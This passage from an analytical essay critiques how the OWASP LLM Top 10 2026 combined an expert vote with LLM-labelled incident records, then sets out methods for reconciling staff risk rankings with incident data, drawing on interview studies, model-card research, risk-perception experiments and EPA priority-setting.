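Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read each record and either chose one of the 20 risks or marked the record out of scope. Lambros and Wilson treated a label as most reliable when all three models agreed on it.

One author then labelled 1,200 records to create an answer key, choosing a first label for each from the text alone and a final label after seeing the models' votes. The first label differed from the models' consensus for about 900 records (75%), but the final label differed for only 553, so the reviewer must have switched to the models' answer at least about 350 times. Some switches will have corrected a hasty first reading, but others may have been deference to the models, and only a second reviewer could have helped to tell which were which.

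In another check, Lambros and Wilson classified 46 incidents that a separate OWASP group had collected. Their results matched the existing labels for 12 of them (26%). They call this "corroboration, not proof", which seems generous because in both checks, labels that people and models chose independently agreed only about a quarter of the time. The 1,200 records may include a disproportionate number of difficult cases, in which case the models did better on the rest.

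Precision was highest for Prompt Injection and Supply Chain (unsafe components from outside suppliers), at 93%. It was lowest, at 13%, for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which concern the databases where an application looks up text by meaning. Hidden Context Exposure, in which an attacker extracts instructions that the developer meant to hide, had a precision of 31%. Attackers often steal those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many records fit both entries. The 323 labels checked by hand to measure precision were all on vulnerability reports, so there is no such measurement for the AIAAIC records.

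Some of the published counts are hard to reconcile. The paper reports 863 incidents of Weaponized LLM Abuse, in which somebody uses AI as a weapon, and attributes the high number to disinformation, synthetic media and deepfakes. But AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in all, so at least 521 of the 863 must have come from the software registers, which rarely describe deepfakes. Either the explanation is wrong or the models misclassified hundreds of vulnerability reports.

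The paper also gives two accounts of the labelling. In one, the models marked 2,394 records as out of scope. In the other, the classifier behind the 2026 ranking files every record under some risk, although about 38% of the answer key is out of scope. The authors don't explain the difference. Perhaps they used an older classifier for the ranking and the three models to check it, in which case the ranking starts from counts that include about 2,400 records the three models marked as out of scope.

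### From counts to ranks

Lambros and Wilson built a Bayesian model to turn the labels into ranks. It starts with assumptions about how often each kind of incident occurs and about the classifier's precision and recall, then updates them with the counts and the hand-checked labels. It produces 16,000 plausible sets of incident rates. They ranked the risks in each set and reported each risk's median rank, with an interval covering 90% of its ranks.

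Most risks have intervals that span ten or more places in the ranking. Sensitive Information Disclosure, the leaking of confidential data, has a narrower interval, from about 1st to 6th.

Part of the paper's explanation of this model is wrong. The paper says that risks with low precision get "large upward corrections" because much of their count is noise, but removing noise should lower a count. If 100 records carry a label and precision is 13%, only 13 are labeled correctly. The correction formula given earlier then divides by recall, which raises the number to 26 if recall is 50% and to 130 if it is 10%. The corrected count exceeds the original only when recall is lower than precision, so low precision makes an upward correction less likely.

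Elsewhere, the authors correctly write that a risk with 30% precision "looks busy" because of misfiled records. They also write that the model corrects upward where it assumes low recall. The mistake therefore seems to be in the explanation, not the calculation.

The assumption about recall may matter more. Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall on AIAAIC records for 16 of the 20 risks, so their model starts from a recall of about 1% and an average precision of 50%. At those averages, each labelled record would represent about 50 actual cases, and seven labelled records would imply about 350 cases in a collection of 342. The model uses a range of values, so its actual corrections may differ, but the assumption, which Lambros and Wilson call conservative, favours risks that appear mostly in AIAAIC.

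### Where the rankings differ

Lambros and Wilson measured agreement between the two rankings with weighted kappa, which treats them as if two coders had produced them and penalises large differences more than small ones. If the penalty grows with the square of the difference in rank, weighted kappa equals Spearman's correlation. For the 17 risks they could measure, kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

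They conclude that agreement is weak, but the interval is also consistent with moderate agreement. Lambros more cautiously writes in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) that there isn't enough signal to say. He also thinks the low figure is due more to badly matched categories than to experts' mistakes.

These five risks had the largest differences, with intervals in brackets:

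| Risk | What it covers | Expert rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | Text that hijacks a model's instructions | 1 (1–2) | 12 (4–18) |
| Persistent Memory Poisoning | False or hostile content planted in a system's long-term memory | 4 (2–7) | 16 (6–20) |
| MCP Tool Interface Exploitation | Attacks through a common standard for connecting models to tools | 7 (5–9) | 16 (6–20) |
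| Misinformation | False or misleading output | 13 (9–16) | 2 (1–5) |
| Weaponized LLM Abuse | Deliberate use of AI to cause harm | 17 (13–20) | 8 (3–15) |

The two intervals overlap for memory poisoning, tool interfaces and weaponized abuse, so only Prompt Injection and Misinformation show a clear difference. Memory poisoning and tool interfaces are new threats with almost no recorded incidents, and an incident rank anywhere from 6th to 20th is very weak evidence against the experts' ranking. Lambros and Wilson say the experts placed both threats in their top five, although tool interfaces rank seventh in their own figures.

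The paper suggests that Prompt Injection has a low incident count because developers defend against it so actively that few attacks succeed. On RockCyber, Lambros adds another explanation. CVE entries describe a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, whereas a model that obeys a malicious instruction is working as designed and often has no flaw to patch. The low count may therefore partly reflect successful defense, or successful attacks may be common but missing from the registers. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes no count of blocked attacks.

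The case for Misinformation has a different weakness. The project's leaders argue, Help Net Security reports, that it has become more dangerous because models' answers now trigger tool calls, generate code and authorise actions. But Lambros and Wilson trace its high incident rank to deepfakes and AI-generated disinformation in AIAAIC. Those incidents are poor evidence of how often a coding assistant's false answer breaks a company's software.

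They put the probability that the vote and the records disagree about Misinformation at 99%, and warn that this figure doesn't measure how underrated the risk is. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a less cautious blog post from a security company, says that many teams judge the risk by how people once used LLMs, and that even its higher place on the new list is probably too low.

Near the top, the experts' ranking and the incident records agree most clearly on Sensitive Information Disclosure, which ranks high in both. Three other risks have no dependable incident rank: Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, Data and Model Poisoning (tampering with training data or models), and Unbounded Consumption (requests that exhaust a system's resources or run up its costs). Nearly all their records come from only one of the two kinds of source, so recall could not be estimated.

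### What the robustness test covered

Lambros and Wilson tested the incident ranking with four other classifiers and a comparison with the answer key. The expert ranking comes from a survey, so no classifier could have changed it. Yet they call the expert ranking "robust" despite the weak agreement, because it did not change in these tests.

The test compared the classifier behind the 2026 ranking with four language models that labelled the same evaluation records. Under a rule set in advance, a model would win only if it had a higher balanced accuracy (recall averaged over the categories) than the classifier and passed a significance test. The classifier scored 0.863, and the four models scored between 0.691 and 0.744.

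The order of the risks by the classifier's labels had a Spearman correlation of 0.918 with their order in the answer key, and none of the four models did measurably better. The incident ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend much on which of these models labels the incidents.

Even this narrower result needs qualification. The paper calls the four models "frontier" classifiers, but they date from 2024 and 2025, and three of them are the models that supposedly labelled the corpus. The answer key was also used in setting the model's corrections, and it contains decisions one reviewer made after seeing those three models' votes. If the reviewer and the models shared a misunderstanding of a category, the test would not reveal it.

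To test the expert ranking, OWASP could survey a second panel of experts or apply the redrawing method described earlier to its 29 respondents. The published intervals already suggest that the experts' top-ranked risk is secure in first place, but that many of the lower places are not secure.

Lambros and Wilson also argue that weak agreement between the vote and the data is not a problem, because the data have a quarter of the weight and are meant to correct the vote only slightly. Strong agreement would presumably have supported the list too, so it is hard to see what level of agreement would have counted against it.

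### Three-quarters vote, one-quarter data

To combine the two rankings, Lambros and Wilson put the vote and the incident rates on a common scale, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Each risk's score is then 0.75 times its vote plus 0.25 times its incident rate. They repeat this for all 16,000 sets of rates, each paired with a plausible version of the expert ranking. They use only the vote to score the three risks without a dependable incident rank.

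According to Help Net Security, the project's leaders explain the split by calling the list a consensus product and saying that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgment. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision. These are sensible reasons for giving the data less weight than the vote, but not for choosing 0.25 over 0.1 or 0.4.

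The ten risks that stayed on the list fall into three tiers. The top tier contains Prompt Injection, with a 99% probability of ranking in the top three, and Sensitive Information Disclosure, with a 95% probability. Lambros and Wilson don't rank one above the other, because a simpler method that combines ranks puts disclosure first. The middle tier contains Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning, and Excessive Agency (giving an AI system more power to act than it needs).

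The other five risks form the bottom tier. Unbounded Consumption reaches the top five in about a third of the draws, and the other four do so in fewer than one in twenty. According to the paper, a quarter weight can move a risk by a full tier when the vote and the data are far apart. Misinformation has the widest gap between the two but stays in the bottom tier.

The paper doesn't report the ranking with equal weight on the vote and the data, but the published ranks allow a rough calculation. With a quarter of the weight on the data, Prompt Injection has an average rank of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75 and Misinformation has 10.25. With equal weights, the averages are 6.5 and 7.5. Misinformation ranks higher once the data have more than about 55% of the weight. The actual method combines rates instead of ranks, so the crossing point would differ. Even so, with equal weights Prompt Injection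 would probably drop out of the top two, while Sensitive Information Disclosure would stay near the top at any weight.

Equal weights would also increase the blend's advantage for risks that experts rank highly but that lack usable data. Suppose two risks both score 1 on the vote. The first has an average incident rate, which counts as 0, and the second has no dependable rate. The current blend scores them 0.75 and 1. Equal weights would lower the first to 0.5 and leave the second at 1. Giving both risks the same assumed incident rate, with a wide range of uncertainty, would avoid this advantage.

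### The published list

SC Media gives the order of the official list, and Invicti compares it with the previous edition:

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Tier in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | Leading pair |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | Leading pair |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Middle |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Middle |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Middle |
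| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Bottom |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Bottom |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | Bottom |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Bottom |
| Improper Output Handling (software that trusts a model's output without checking it) | 5 | 10 | Bottom |

The published order fits the tiers exactly, but neither independently confirms the other, because OWASP used the same number of records and the same weights, and Lambros and Wilson lead the project. The official list also gives exact places to the last four risks, which Lambros and Wilson decline to do because their draws don't separate those risks.

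The data changed the order less than the publicity suggests. Unbounded Consumption climbed the most, but it did so because of the vote, since it had no dependable incident rank. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, says the vote and the data agree most clearly on Excessive Agency. Misinformation, which rose two places, is the clearest case of the incident data raising a risk that voters had ranked low.

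Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* repeats the official document's claim that Prompt Injection would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. It comes 12th of 20 in the corrected ranking, but the interval runs from 4th to 18th, so a place in the top ten is quite possible.

OWASP also kept all six new candidates off the list, regardless of their scores. The experts ranked Persistent Memory Poisoning fourth, yet it has no entry of its own, while Misinformation, which they ranked 13th, is seventh on the list. OWASP may have a good reason, because its separate list for AI agents covers systems that carry memory between sessions. But with the new candidates excluded, the votes and incidents decided only the order of ten risks already on the list.

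## Finding out why the two lists differ

OWASP's voters ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked twelfth by incident count, and nobody could tell whether defences were stopping the attacks, the registers were missing them or the voters were wrong. A company that finds such a gap between its own staff's ranking and the records can investigate further by asking its staff more questions and looking at data that outsiders never see.

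There are six likely explanations, and each predicts something that a company can check:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Staff misjudge the risk | They also guess wrongly about events the company has counted, such as entries in its own log |
| Many incidents go unreported | A source with better coverage moves the risk towards the staff's rank |
| Safeguards prevent the incidents | The safeguard stops real attempts, and incidents are far more common where it is missing |
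| Staff are thinking about the future | Their answers about the past twelve months fit the records, and their answers about coming years do not |
| Staff mean something else by "priority" | The gap shrinks when the company compares likelihood answers with counts and severity answers with recorded losses |
| The harm falls outside the respondents' jobs | Staff who are responsible for the harm rank it higher than their colleagues do |

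Several of these explanations can be true at once. Because ranks are relative, an error in counting one risk can also create a gap between the lists for another. If the records miss most leaks, fraud moves up a place even though the fraud count is correct. Staff may also have held back their real opinions, and the company should rule this out before it tries to explain their answers.

### Gaps that come from the question

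The meaning of "priority" and the time horizon are the easiest explanations to check, because a well-designed survey has already collected the answers. Suppose staff rank leaks first of ten harms for priority, fifth for likelihood and second for severity, while in the records leaks rank seventh by number of incidents and fourth by average loss. Priority and incident count differ by six places, but likelihood and incident count differ by only two, as do severity and average loss. Most of the six-place gap therefore comes from comparing priority with incident count, which measure different things.

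If the survey asked only about "priority", the company can ask a random sample of respondents how they interpreted the word. It can also rerun the question, asking a random half of the staff about likelihood and the other half about severity.

If staff's answers disagree with the records only when the question is about the next few years, next year's incidents will provide some evidence on whether staff were right to expect a change. If staff predict every year that a common harm will surge, and it never does, their prediction starts to look like a misjudgement.

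### What 35 developers at IBM ranked first

Lee and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how a job affects a ranking. Before each interview, the developer chose the three principles that were most concerning for their product from a list of eight that included fairness and accountability. The developer then ranked five risks, all listed under those three principles, by importance "for this particular AI agent" and explained their choices.

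The developers' reasons were mostly about the product. Fourteen of the 35 considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, and 13 considered whether it would put users off. Twelve considered how bad a failure in production would be, 11 whether the risk would break regulations, and nine whether it mattered to clients or current business goals. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put product and business risks ahead of job displacement and end-user privacy. They contrast this with a survey of around 10,000 people in ten countries, in which privacy and the availability of jobs were among the top concerns about AI.

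The ranking task provides little evidence about job displacement. The risk was listed under the principle of human, social and environmental wellbeing, so only the few developers who had chosen that principle could rank it. One who ranked it put it fourth of five. The developers' lack of interest shows mainly in their choice of principles. The wording also encouraged this lack of interest, since someone who builds a customer-support agent may think job losses matter a great deal to society but very little to "this particular AI agent".

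The conclusion about privacy needs more qualification. In the appendix's individual rankings, at least 11 of the 35 developers ranked sharing confidential information first, as did most of those who had that risk among their five. But the item combined personal data with company secrets, and the developers' reasons were often commercial. One said that clients always worry about personal information reaching outside tools, and another was thinking of proprietary data. These developers took leaks seriously as a threat to the product, but may still have given little thought to users' privacy for its own sake. In a company survey that lists only "data leakage", both concerns would produce the same high rank.

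The developers also considered how ready they were to deal with a risk. Fourteen thought about how robust the system already was, and they tended to rank a risk lower if they trusted the model and tools. One ranked mistaken tool calls last because the team had adopted an established method for guiding the agent, and because larger models "don't hallucinate anymore". Nine considered how hard a risk would be to fix, ranking it lower if the fix looked easy and higher if nobody quite knew how to fix it. A low rank can therefore mean that a risk is harmless, that the team has already solved it, or that the team could solve it easily.

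Fifteen developers described taking limited responsibility for risks that came from another team's components or that they saw as someone else's job. An engineer on a banking product said "I'm the tech guy" and called regulatory questions "not really my concern". If this division of responsibility explains a gap between the two lists, staff whose job covers a harm should rank it higher than everyone else does. But they may also rank it higher because they know more about it or want a bigger budget. To separate the effect of the job from these other reasons, a company can ask a random half of the staff how important each harm is for their product, and the other half how important it is for the people it affects. If job displacement, for example, ranks several places higher in the second group, the first group was probably answering as product developers.

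All 35 interviewees worked at one company, and Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already dealt with risks in their products, so the interviewees may have been more aware of risks than most. The three people who coded the interviews were IBM employees at the time, though authors from outside the company joined discussions of the codes and themes. Coders from the same company may find a colleague's business reasons natural and record them readily. We also can't learn much from these developers' job boundaries about a frontier developer's researchers, who may work on a general-purpose model with no particular customer in mind.

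### What developers write down

Researchers can also study developers' concerns through their documentation, without asking them anything. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, from Hugging Face in July 2024. They searched for sections on risks, limitations, misuse and similar subjects, and found them in 64,116 cards (14%). Of these sections, 52,983 were the unfilled template. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any risks.

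GPT-4o, a language model, extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from those cards. After removing duplicates and merging similar entries, the researchers had 2,863 distinct risks. GPT-4o also sorted the mentions and the entries in the AI Incident Database into the seven domains of the MIT repository:

| Domain | Mentions in model cards | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
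| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues treat the risks in the MIT repository as researchers' concerns. Those risks were distributed differently, with 18% involving socioeconomic and environmental harm, 17% malicious use, 12% privacy and security, 7% overreliance and 6% misinformation.

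Rao and colleagues describe malicious use and misinformation as blind spots of both groups. Malicious use does have very different shares in developers' model cards and in the incidents. About 30% of the weight would have to move to make the shares equal across all domains, most of it to malicious use. But the seven domains come in almost the same order in both lists, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96, depending on which of the two smallest domains comes last in the cards. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, developers' concerns and incidents from the same database had a correlation of −0.72. The two studies used different lists and covered different developers, so neither correlation is a general measure of how well developers understand AI harm.

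Each risk's share of the mentions in the cards also depends heavily on copying. Rao and colleagues included duplicates among the 37,401 mentions they used for this comparison because they wanted to capture how often developers report each risk. But many developers adapt someone else's model and keep its risk section. If 1,000 of them copied a card that listed six risks, those copies would account for 16% of all mentions, though perhaps only one person had thought about the risks.

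A model card can show that a developer considered a risk worth telling users about, but not how the developer ranks that risk or how much work went into reducing it. A developer who has fixed a leak has little reason to list it as a limitation, so a risk may be missing from the card because the developer took it seriously and controlled it well. Developers also write cards before anyone knows how people will use the model, whereas incidents happen during use and usually harm someone.

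Sorting errors may also affect the size of the blind spot. GPT-4o agreed with the MIT repository's own labels 83% of the time, and many of its apparent errors involved malicious use or misinformation, which overlap with other domains. These errors seem too few to explain the gap between 4% and 22%. Between October 2022 and July 2024, malicious use rose fourfold as a share of the catalogue of distinct risks, to 4%. Rao and colleagues think this is related to the spread of models that handle images and sound as well as text, though it may mean that developers were learning from events.

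### How well people judge frequencies

The classic evidence that people misjudge risks comes from asking them about causes of death, for which good statistics exist. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans, and how many times more.

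The participants usually chose correctly when one cause of death was at least twice as common as the other, but some of their mistakes were very large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students knew that strokes killed more, and on average the students thought accidents were 25 times as common. They knew that car accidents killed more people than diabetes, but put the ratio at 356 to 1 when it was 1.4 to 1.

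In another experiment, 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes. One group first learned that about 50,000 people died in motor vehicle accidents. These are some of that group's average estimates:

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
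| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes. The other group, which was given 1,000 deaths by electrocution as a starting figure, made the same kind of error but generally gave lower estimates. A figure in a staff survey's instructions could influence the answers in the same way.

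This error mostly shrinks the differences between causes of death without reversing their order. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the estimates differ by a factor of only 68. Yet among the seven causes in the table, only homicide and diabetes are in the wrong order. If staff make the same error about AI risks, their weights will be too close together, but that alone can't move a risk from seventh place to first. A difference in rank requires a mistake about the particular risk, such as the one about diabetes.

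Lichtenstein and colleagues found many such mistakes. People overestimated deaths from sensational causes, such as floods and homicide, and underestimated deaths from quiet ones, such as asthma and stroke. The researchers thought newspapers might be partly responsible. They explained to another group how media coverage and vivid memories were likely to affect their answers, and asked for better ones. On average, 54% of that group's answers were closer to the truth than the original group's average, compared with 52% among people who got no explanation. Simply warning staff about their biases is therefore unlikely to help.

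Later researchers accepted the pattern for rare and common causes but questioned the explanation. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, point out that the pattern could appear even if people's knowledge is roughly right. When memory is unreliable, estimates move towards the average, so people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. In their tests, this account did about as well as one in which people count the deaths they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances.

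The claim about sensational causes has less support. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with German and Swiss replications that he had co-written. The media overreported dramatic causes in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the original. Combined, the data favoured the hypothesis of no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one. People's estimates followed the deaths they knew of in their own social circle much more closely than they followed media coverage. Pachur compared ranks, so he could have missed errors that changed the estimates without changing their order.

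None of these participants were judging technology they had built themselves, but the findings suggest a useful check. Lambros and Wilson suspected that security practitioners vote for whatever they have read about lately. If Pachur is right, an engineer's ranking may depend more on what has gone wrong for close colleagues. A company could ask respondents which harms they have dealt with, heard about from colleagues or read about in the news, then see which kind of exposure best predicts their rankings.

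A more direct test is to ask staff how many cases of each harm the company logged last year. If it logged 15 leaks and staff typically guess 200, they have overestimated the number. Unreported incidents and successful safeguards can't explain the error, because the question was about the log. If staff guess about 15 and still rank leaks first, they have some other reason for the ranking. The company can then show them the true figures and ask for a new ranking. Anyone who moves leaks down because of the figures was probably mistaken before.

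### When the records are at fault

People can't report a harm they don't know about, and someone whose address a chatbot gives to a stranger may never find out. If under-reporting causes most of the gaps, we would expect staff to rank harms that victims rarely notice above their place in the records, and to rank conspicuous harms, such as robotaxi crashes, closer to their place in the records. The company can have two people label every harm on the list as noticeable or not, without seeing either ranking, and then check whether the gaps follow this pattern.

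Slow harms are also easy to miss. Rao and colleagues give this as a reason why socioeconomic and environmental harms feature so much more in research than in the incident database. New kinds of incident, even conspicuous ones, may be missing from the database because of reporting delays.

For a single harm, the best test of under-reporting is a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as the company's log, customer complaints or a regulator's files. Under-reporting explains most of the gap if leaks rise from seventh to second there, but little of it if they stay seventh in a source that would have caught them. If the source covers only the company's products, the company should compare it with staff's answers about those products.

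### The prevention effect

A risk may cause few incidents because people took it seriously and controlled it. This is the prevention effect, and where it applies, a low count is a sign of success. But any team can claim this explanation, including one that spent years guarding against a risk that would never have caused harm.

The interviews at IBM suggest the effect does not always produce a gap. Developers who trusted their controls ranked the risk lower, so a well-controlled risk might come near the bottom of both lists. The gap appears when staff picture the hazard without its safeguards. The company can therefore ask staff to rank each harm twice, once with today's safeguards and once without. If staff rank leaks first without safeguards and eighth with them, they believe the safeguards work.

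To find out whether staff are right, the company needs to know what would have happened without the safeguard. It can look for products or periods that lacked it. When it introduces a new filter, it can switch it on for a random half of accounts first and count incidents in both halves for a month. That is defensible for minor harms but not for help with weapons, where the company should compare protected and unprotected versions of the model in a closed test. A large difference in that test would show that the safeguard can stop an attempt, but the number of incidents it prevents also depends on how many people try.

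### Leaks rank first with staff and seventh in the records

Suppose a company's staff rank leaks of private information first among ten harms, but leaks come seventh in the public records. The developers whom Gao and colleagues surveyed similarly ranked leaks second, while leaks came seventh in the recorded incidents. The company in this example asked staff how often each harm had occurred in its own products over the past twelve months, so the meaning of "priority" and the time horizon don't explain the gap. Staff in every department ranked leaks first, including departments with no responsibility for privacy.

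The public records cover every company's products, so one company's filter can't explain the order of harms in them. So the company ranks the ten harms again using its own log. Leaks are still seventh, with 15 entries, while the most common harm has 400. The company then collects four kinds of evidence, shown here with invented numbers.

The company spends $3 million a year on preventing leaks, more than it spends on preventing any other harm. This spending may have reduced the recorded harm from leaks, but the amount spent is weak evidence that it did, because the company may have chosen that amount out of the same fear that led staff to rank leaks first.

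**Blocked attempts.** A filter blocked 30,000 of the model's answers last year. A reviewer reads a random sample of 300 and finds that 240 were false alarms and 60 would have given someone's private details to a person with no right to them. The filter therefore stopped about 6,000 real leaks, with a 95% interval of roughly 4,600 to 7,400.

**Internal logs.** The log records only the 15 leaks that the company noticed. To measure how many it misses, testers leak the details of 40 invented customers, and the monitoring system catches 30. At that rate, 15 logged leaks imply about 20 real ones. If real leaks are as easy to spot as the planted ones, under-reporting within the company is too small to explain the low rank.

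**Exposure.** The log contains 0.3 leaks per million sessions, over 50 million sessions in which the assistant could read personal files. An older product without the filter had six logged leaks in only 200,000 such sessions, or 30 per million. At that rate, the assistant would have had about 1,500 leaks. The 95% interval is wide, from about 550 to 3,300, because the estimate is based on only six leaks.

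The estimates of 6,000 and 1,500 leaks may differ because people retry failed requests, so one intended leak is counted several times among the blocked answers. The older product may also have had different customers. But even the lowest figure, 550, is far above the 15 log entries for leaks and exceeds the 400 for the most common harm. The prevention effect is the best explanation for the low rank of leaks in this company's log. It may also explain the public ranking if other companies use similar filters, but this company's data can't establish that.

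Other results would have supported other conclusions:

| Control spending | Blocked attempts | Internal log | Exposure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Many real ones | Few leaks | High | Prevention effect, especially if leaks are common without the filter |
| High or low | Many or few | Many leaks that never became public | High | Under-reporting |
| Low | Few real ones | Few leaks | High | Staff overestimate how often leaks happen |
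| High or low | Few real ones | Few leaks | Low but growing | Too early to tell |
| High | Few real ones | Few leaks | High | Either attackers have given up or the controls guard against very little |
| High | Nobody has counted | Few leaks | High | Prevention and wasted effort look the same |

If the reviewer had found no real leaks among the 300 blocked answers, the true share could still have been as high as 1%, or 300 leaks a year. That many would move leaks up a few places in the log, so the company would need a larger sample before telling staff they were wrong.

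The third row also concerns only frequency. An engineer who ranks leaks first may be thinking of a single failure that exposes ten million medical records. Fifteen small leaks in a year are almost no evidence of how likely such a failure is, so the company would have to examine the engineer's severity estimate separately.

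## Using the comparison to set priorities

A company that has compared the two lists and has some idea why they differ still has to decide which risks to work on first. It can keep the lists side by side and judge each risk separately, combine them using fixed weights, or start with the staff's estimates and update them with incident counts.

Keeping the lists side by side shows where they disagree. A manager who sees that leaks rank first with staff and seventh in the records will ask why, whereas a combined rank of fourth hides the difference. But somebody has to settle each disagreement by hand, and a team that wants money for its project can cite whichever list gives its risk the higher rank.

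A fixed blend, such as OWASP's three-quarters vote and one-quarter data, prevents this if the company chooses the split before it sees the lists. But the split is the same for a risk with 400 recorded incidents and a risk with none. Suppose staff assign a weight of 0.20 to help with bioweapons, and the company enters zero as the weight from the records. The blended weight is 0.15, whether the records cover two months or twenty years.

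Updating avoids this problem because it gives the records more weight as they accumulate. It works only if staff estimated how many incidents happen per year, so a company that asked them for importance ratings instead has to use one of the other two methods.

### Updating an estimate with counts

Suppose staff expect two incidents of a certain harm a year but aren't very sure. The company treats their estimate as equivalent to half a year of observation with one incident. It then records six incidents in two years. Combining the two gives seven incidents in 2.5 years, or 2.8 a year.

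Statisticians call this the gamma-Poisson model. It assumes that incidents happen independently at a constant average rate, so the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. A gamma distribution describes how unsure staff are about the rate. If staff expect *m* incidents a year, their belief is worth *b* years of data, and the company records *x* incidents in *t* years, then:

> updated rate = (*m* × *b* + *x*) / (*b* + *t*)

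This is also a weighted average, with a weight of *b*/(*b* + *t*) on the staff's estimate and the rest on the recorded rate. In the example, the staff's estimate of 2 has a weight of 20% and the recorded rate of 3 has a weight of 80%. After two more years of records, the weight on the staff's estimate would fall to 11%. The updated rate is still uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 5.2.

The company can work out what a belief is worth from the range that staff give:

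> *b* = *m* / (standard deviation)²

If staff expect two incidents a year with a standard deviation of 2, their estimate carries as much weight as half a year of incident records (the mean divided by the variance, or 2/4). This estimate is vague, allowing a rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 7.4 a year. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would carry as much weight as eight years of records, and the updated rate would be 2.2. Overconfident staff therefore have too much influence on the result, so a company that has scored their calibration should widen their ranges before the update.

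If staff have read the log for the past two years, their estimate already reflects those six incidents. To avoid counting them twice, the company should update the estimate only with incidents that happen after the survey. If the log includes only half of all incidents, two years of logging count as one year of complete records, and the updated rate is 7/1.5, or 4.7. When use of the product is growing, the company should replace years with a measure of exposure, such as millions of sessions.

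### A catastrophe that has not happened

Suppose staff estimate the rate of some catastrophe at 0.01 a year, and the company gives that estimate as much weight as ten years of data. After two years without a catastrophe, the updated rate is 0.1/12, or about 0.008, whereas the records alone would give a rate of zero.

The estimate barely changes because, as with the zero-count bound, a short period without incidents is weak evidence about a rare event. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, there would be an 82% chance of no catastrophe in two years. By contrast, six incidents in two years almost rule out a rate ten times higher or lower than the two a year that staff expected. Incident data should therefore be able to move a common harm far up or down the ranking, but should hardly move a rare catastrophe that hasn't happened.

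One objection is that this shields judgement from evidence, because anyone can claim that a belief is worth ten years of data, or a thousand. If it is counted as a thousand, fifty years without a catastrophe would lower the estimated rate only from 0.01 to 0.0095.

The objection is partly right. A single catastrophe in the two years would raise the model's estimate ninefold, to 0.09, but the company needs a way to revise the estimate before one happens. It can do this by breaking the estimate into steps that it can mostly observe. Suppose staff reached 0.01 by assuming ten serious attempts a year, a 2% chance that each gets past the safeguards, and a 5% chance that a success leads to catastrophe. The company can count attempts, and its testers can attack the safeguards. If the testers get through 10% of the time, the estimate rises to 0.05 without anyone having been harmed. Only the chance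 that a success leads to catastrophe still depends mainly on judgement.

The company should also fix the value of *b* before it looks at the counts, and show the result for a smaller value. If the belief counts for only one year, the updated rate is 0.003. If the catastrophe ranks the same at 0.003 and 0.008, disagreement over *b* doesn't affect the decision.

### EPA's ranking of 31 problems

In *Unfinished Business* (1987), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to use staff judgement to set priorities. Richard Morgenstern, whose office published the study, describes the process in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). About 75 career managers and experts formed four groups, one each for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials.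 Each group ranked 31 environmental problems over about nine months.

Nobody combined the four rankings into one list. No single problem ranked near the top, or near the bottom, of all four, so the order of a combined list would have depended on how EPA weighed cancer cases against ecological damage such as dead rivers.

The experts also had much less data than they had hoped. They knew a good deal about some 30 hazardous air pollutants, but there were hundreds or even thousands of other candidates. They had to guess whether those 30 were a small part of the problem or whether EPA had studied the worst ones first. Many of the scientists found such guesses disturbing at the start, but by the end the participants were confident in their rankings. Their confidence is weak evidence that the rankings were right, because nobody checked them against later harm.

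EPA then compared the rankings with its own programmes and with opinion polls:

| Problem | Risk, according to staff | EPA's effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
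| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | High | Low | High |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

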